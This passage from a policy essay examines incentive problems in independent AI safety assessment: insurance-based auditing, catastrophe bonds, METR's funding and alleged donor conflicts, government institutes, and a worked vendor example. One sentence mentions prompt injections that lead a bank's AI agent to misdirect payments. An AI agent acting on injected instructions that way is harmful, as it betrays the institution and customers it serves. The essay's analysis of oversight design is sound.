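*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead proposes making developers buy insurance against the harm their models cause. The insurer would decide what testing it needed before setting a price. If it hired a lenient assessor, it would charge too little and later pay the claims from its own capital. This would give the insurer a financial reason to want careful testing. Licensed verifiers have the opposite incentive because they lose customers by being strict.

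Some insurers already work this way on a small scale. They often base policies for AI risks on simulations that test how likely a system is to make errors, which creates "a de facto audit", according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. An insurer may also have more reason to pay for safety than any one of its customers. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of fireproofing a house, which also protects the neighbours, so a company that insures the whole street gains more than the homeowner does.

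An insurer could still profit by exaggerating a danger and charging more. Competition among insurers would limit this, but few offer such policies now. The public might also learn very little, since the insurer needs the test results only to set its price.

The main difficulty is the size of the potential losses. Anthropic warned in the filing for its share offering that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for AI errors. Leading developers want billions of dollars in cover, and George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told Hindustan Times that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". An executive at the broker Aon said in AI Central's *The coverage gap* that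 insurers can absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. They worry more about a fault in a widely used model that would lead thousands of companies to claim at once.

A low coverage limit also weakens the insurer's reason to test. Suppose a $1 million test would lead a developer to make changes that halved a 1% yearly chance of a $5 billion disaster. The expected benefit to everyone is $25 million a year. An insurer whose policy stops at $50 million would save only $250,000 a year in expected claims, less than the test costs. To recover that cost within a year, the insurer would have to bear at least $200 million of the loss.

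AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising more capital for insurance through catastrophe bonds, which regulators could require as a condition of a licence. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity and receive regular payments from the developer, but would lose some or all of their investment if a defined disaster occurred. They would therefore want a reliable assessment before buying the bonds.

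Trout (2024) proposes a government programme that would charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on the risk. This solves the capacity problem more fully, but part of the original argument no longer applies, because the officials setting the fee would not lose their own money if they set it too low. Trout also recommends basing the fee on the computing power used, adjusted for efficiency. If nothing else affected the fee, a developer would pay the same whether its safeguards were good or bad.

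Another criticism is that insurers lack the information to judge the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to check whether customers' security controls existed. A law requiring insurance would need to give insurers a right to inspect the developer, or they might charge a high price for a risk they did not understand.

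The Common Dreams essay adds that nobody can compensate people for a catastrophe on the scale some developers warn about. Insurance could still be useful if it led someone to test the model beforehand, but an insurer that thinks a disaster would bankrupt it has little reason to spend money making one slightly less likely. The arrangement therefore seems better suited to frequent, limited losses, such as those from prompt injections that make a bank's agent misdirect payments. No measure in Kalkar and colleagues' survey appears to require this insurance.

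### Donors and METR

METR gets nearly all of its money from donors. According to its description of its funding, it takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees or at their direction. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

METR's policy used to be looser. In an undated fundraising post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder said METR was open to gifts from developers' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for outside audits, does accept gifts from such employees, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its funders also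 include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that could gain if audits became more common.

METR announced in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, CNBC reported, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the new commitments may cover several years. Still, the commitments weaken Koivula and Tlaie's complaint that philanthropy is too small to support outside assessment, at least for the best-known evaluator. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, and it competes with developers for the same researchers.

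Some of METR's critics are more concerned about where its donors' money comes from. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times. In September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help to fund two organisations that support METR, the Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the allegation without verifying it.

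Coefficient's chief executive replied that the shares had not gone to Coefficient. Moskovitz said that his foundation held all of them and that he did not benefit personally. Neither organisation appears on METR's published list of supporters, but the list ends with "many others" and does not show what any donor owns.

Forbes estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which would have been worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation. If a damaging report lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, a foundation with a stake of that size would lose $77 million, more than all the commitments METR had just announced. The foundation would have less to give away, though its founder would lose nothing personally.

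METR can reply that a donor has much less control over it than a client would. A donor cannot withhold the next model, and METR names more than a dozen sources of funding, so it could probably survive losing one. That reply would be stronger if METR published the amounts, because readers cannot tell whether one source provides most of the money. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report in November also counts in its favour.

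### Government bodies

A government institute doesn't need fees or donations, though the American and British institutes still need developers' consent to test a model. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could check a developer's management and security, or test a model from the outside, under public supervision. The researchers based this view on a comparison of who audits other industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, and did not measure which arrangement works best. They estimate that a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees.

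According to Founders Pledge, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 directing the government to evaluate frontier models' cyber capabilities before release, with developers giving agencies up to 30 days of early access. The order is the US measure closest to assessment by a government body, but it covers only cyber risk.

Later that month, Dean Ball's *What Should Be Done*, published in Hyperdimensional, gave reasons to doubt that such a body would be politically independent. Senior officials had fired the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within days of his appointment, and its remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of a crisis over dangerous cyber capabilities. Ball also complained that the administration was holding back new models without a published standard for approving them. Political pressure can therefore make an assessor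 too harsh as well as too lenient.

Legislators could give the head of a government institute a fixed term and require the institute to publish the standard it applies. Developers can also submit a model to institutes run by different governments, since no single administration controls them all.

### What Rowan would still sell to Birch

None of these arrangements by itself ends a vendor's other contracts with the developer it assesses. Rowan earns $4 million a year from Birch for hardening and private red teaming, and would earn another $500,000 from the audit. The table assumes, as before, that a harsh report has a 30% chance of ending all the business Birch controls.

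| Arrangement | Business that Birch could take away | Expected loss from a harsh report |
|---|---|---|
| Birch hires Rowan, licensed or not | $4.5 million | $1.35 million |
| A fund, regulator or lottery assigns Rowan | $4 million | $1.2 million |
| An insurer hires Rowan | $4 million | $1.2 million |
| A donor-funded or government body does the audit instead | None | None, apart from future access |

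A pooled fund would remove Birch's fee for the audit but not its contract for hardening, so Rowan's expected loss would fall by only 11%. A lottery would do no better. These reforms work well for an assessor whose only income is from assessments, but they would have little effect on Rowan without a ban on side services.

They also leave Rowan free to sell monitoring to banks. Under a fund, Rowan would profit from exaggerating a sound model's faults if doing so brought in more than $2.2 million of monitoring sales, slightly less than the $2.35 million needed when Birch pays for the audit. Insurance could strengthen this incentive. If an insurer gave discounts to banks that installed a monitor, a frightening report from Rowan could increase both the discount and Rowan's sales.

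If a government or donor-funded body did the audit instead of Rowan, Birch could still hire Rowan for private red teaming and quote the results in its system card. A reader might then see two findings side by side, one from an institute with no contract to lose and one from a vendor with $4 million at stake. A law could require Birch to state beside each finding who chose the assessor and who paid.
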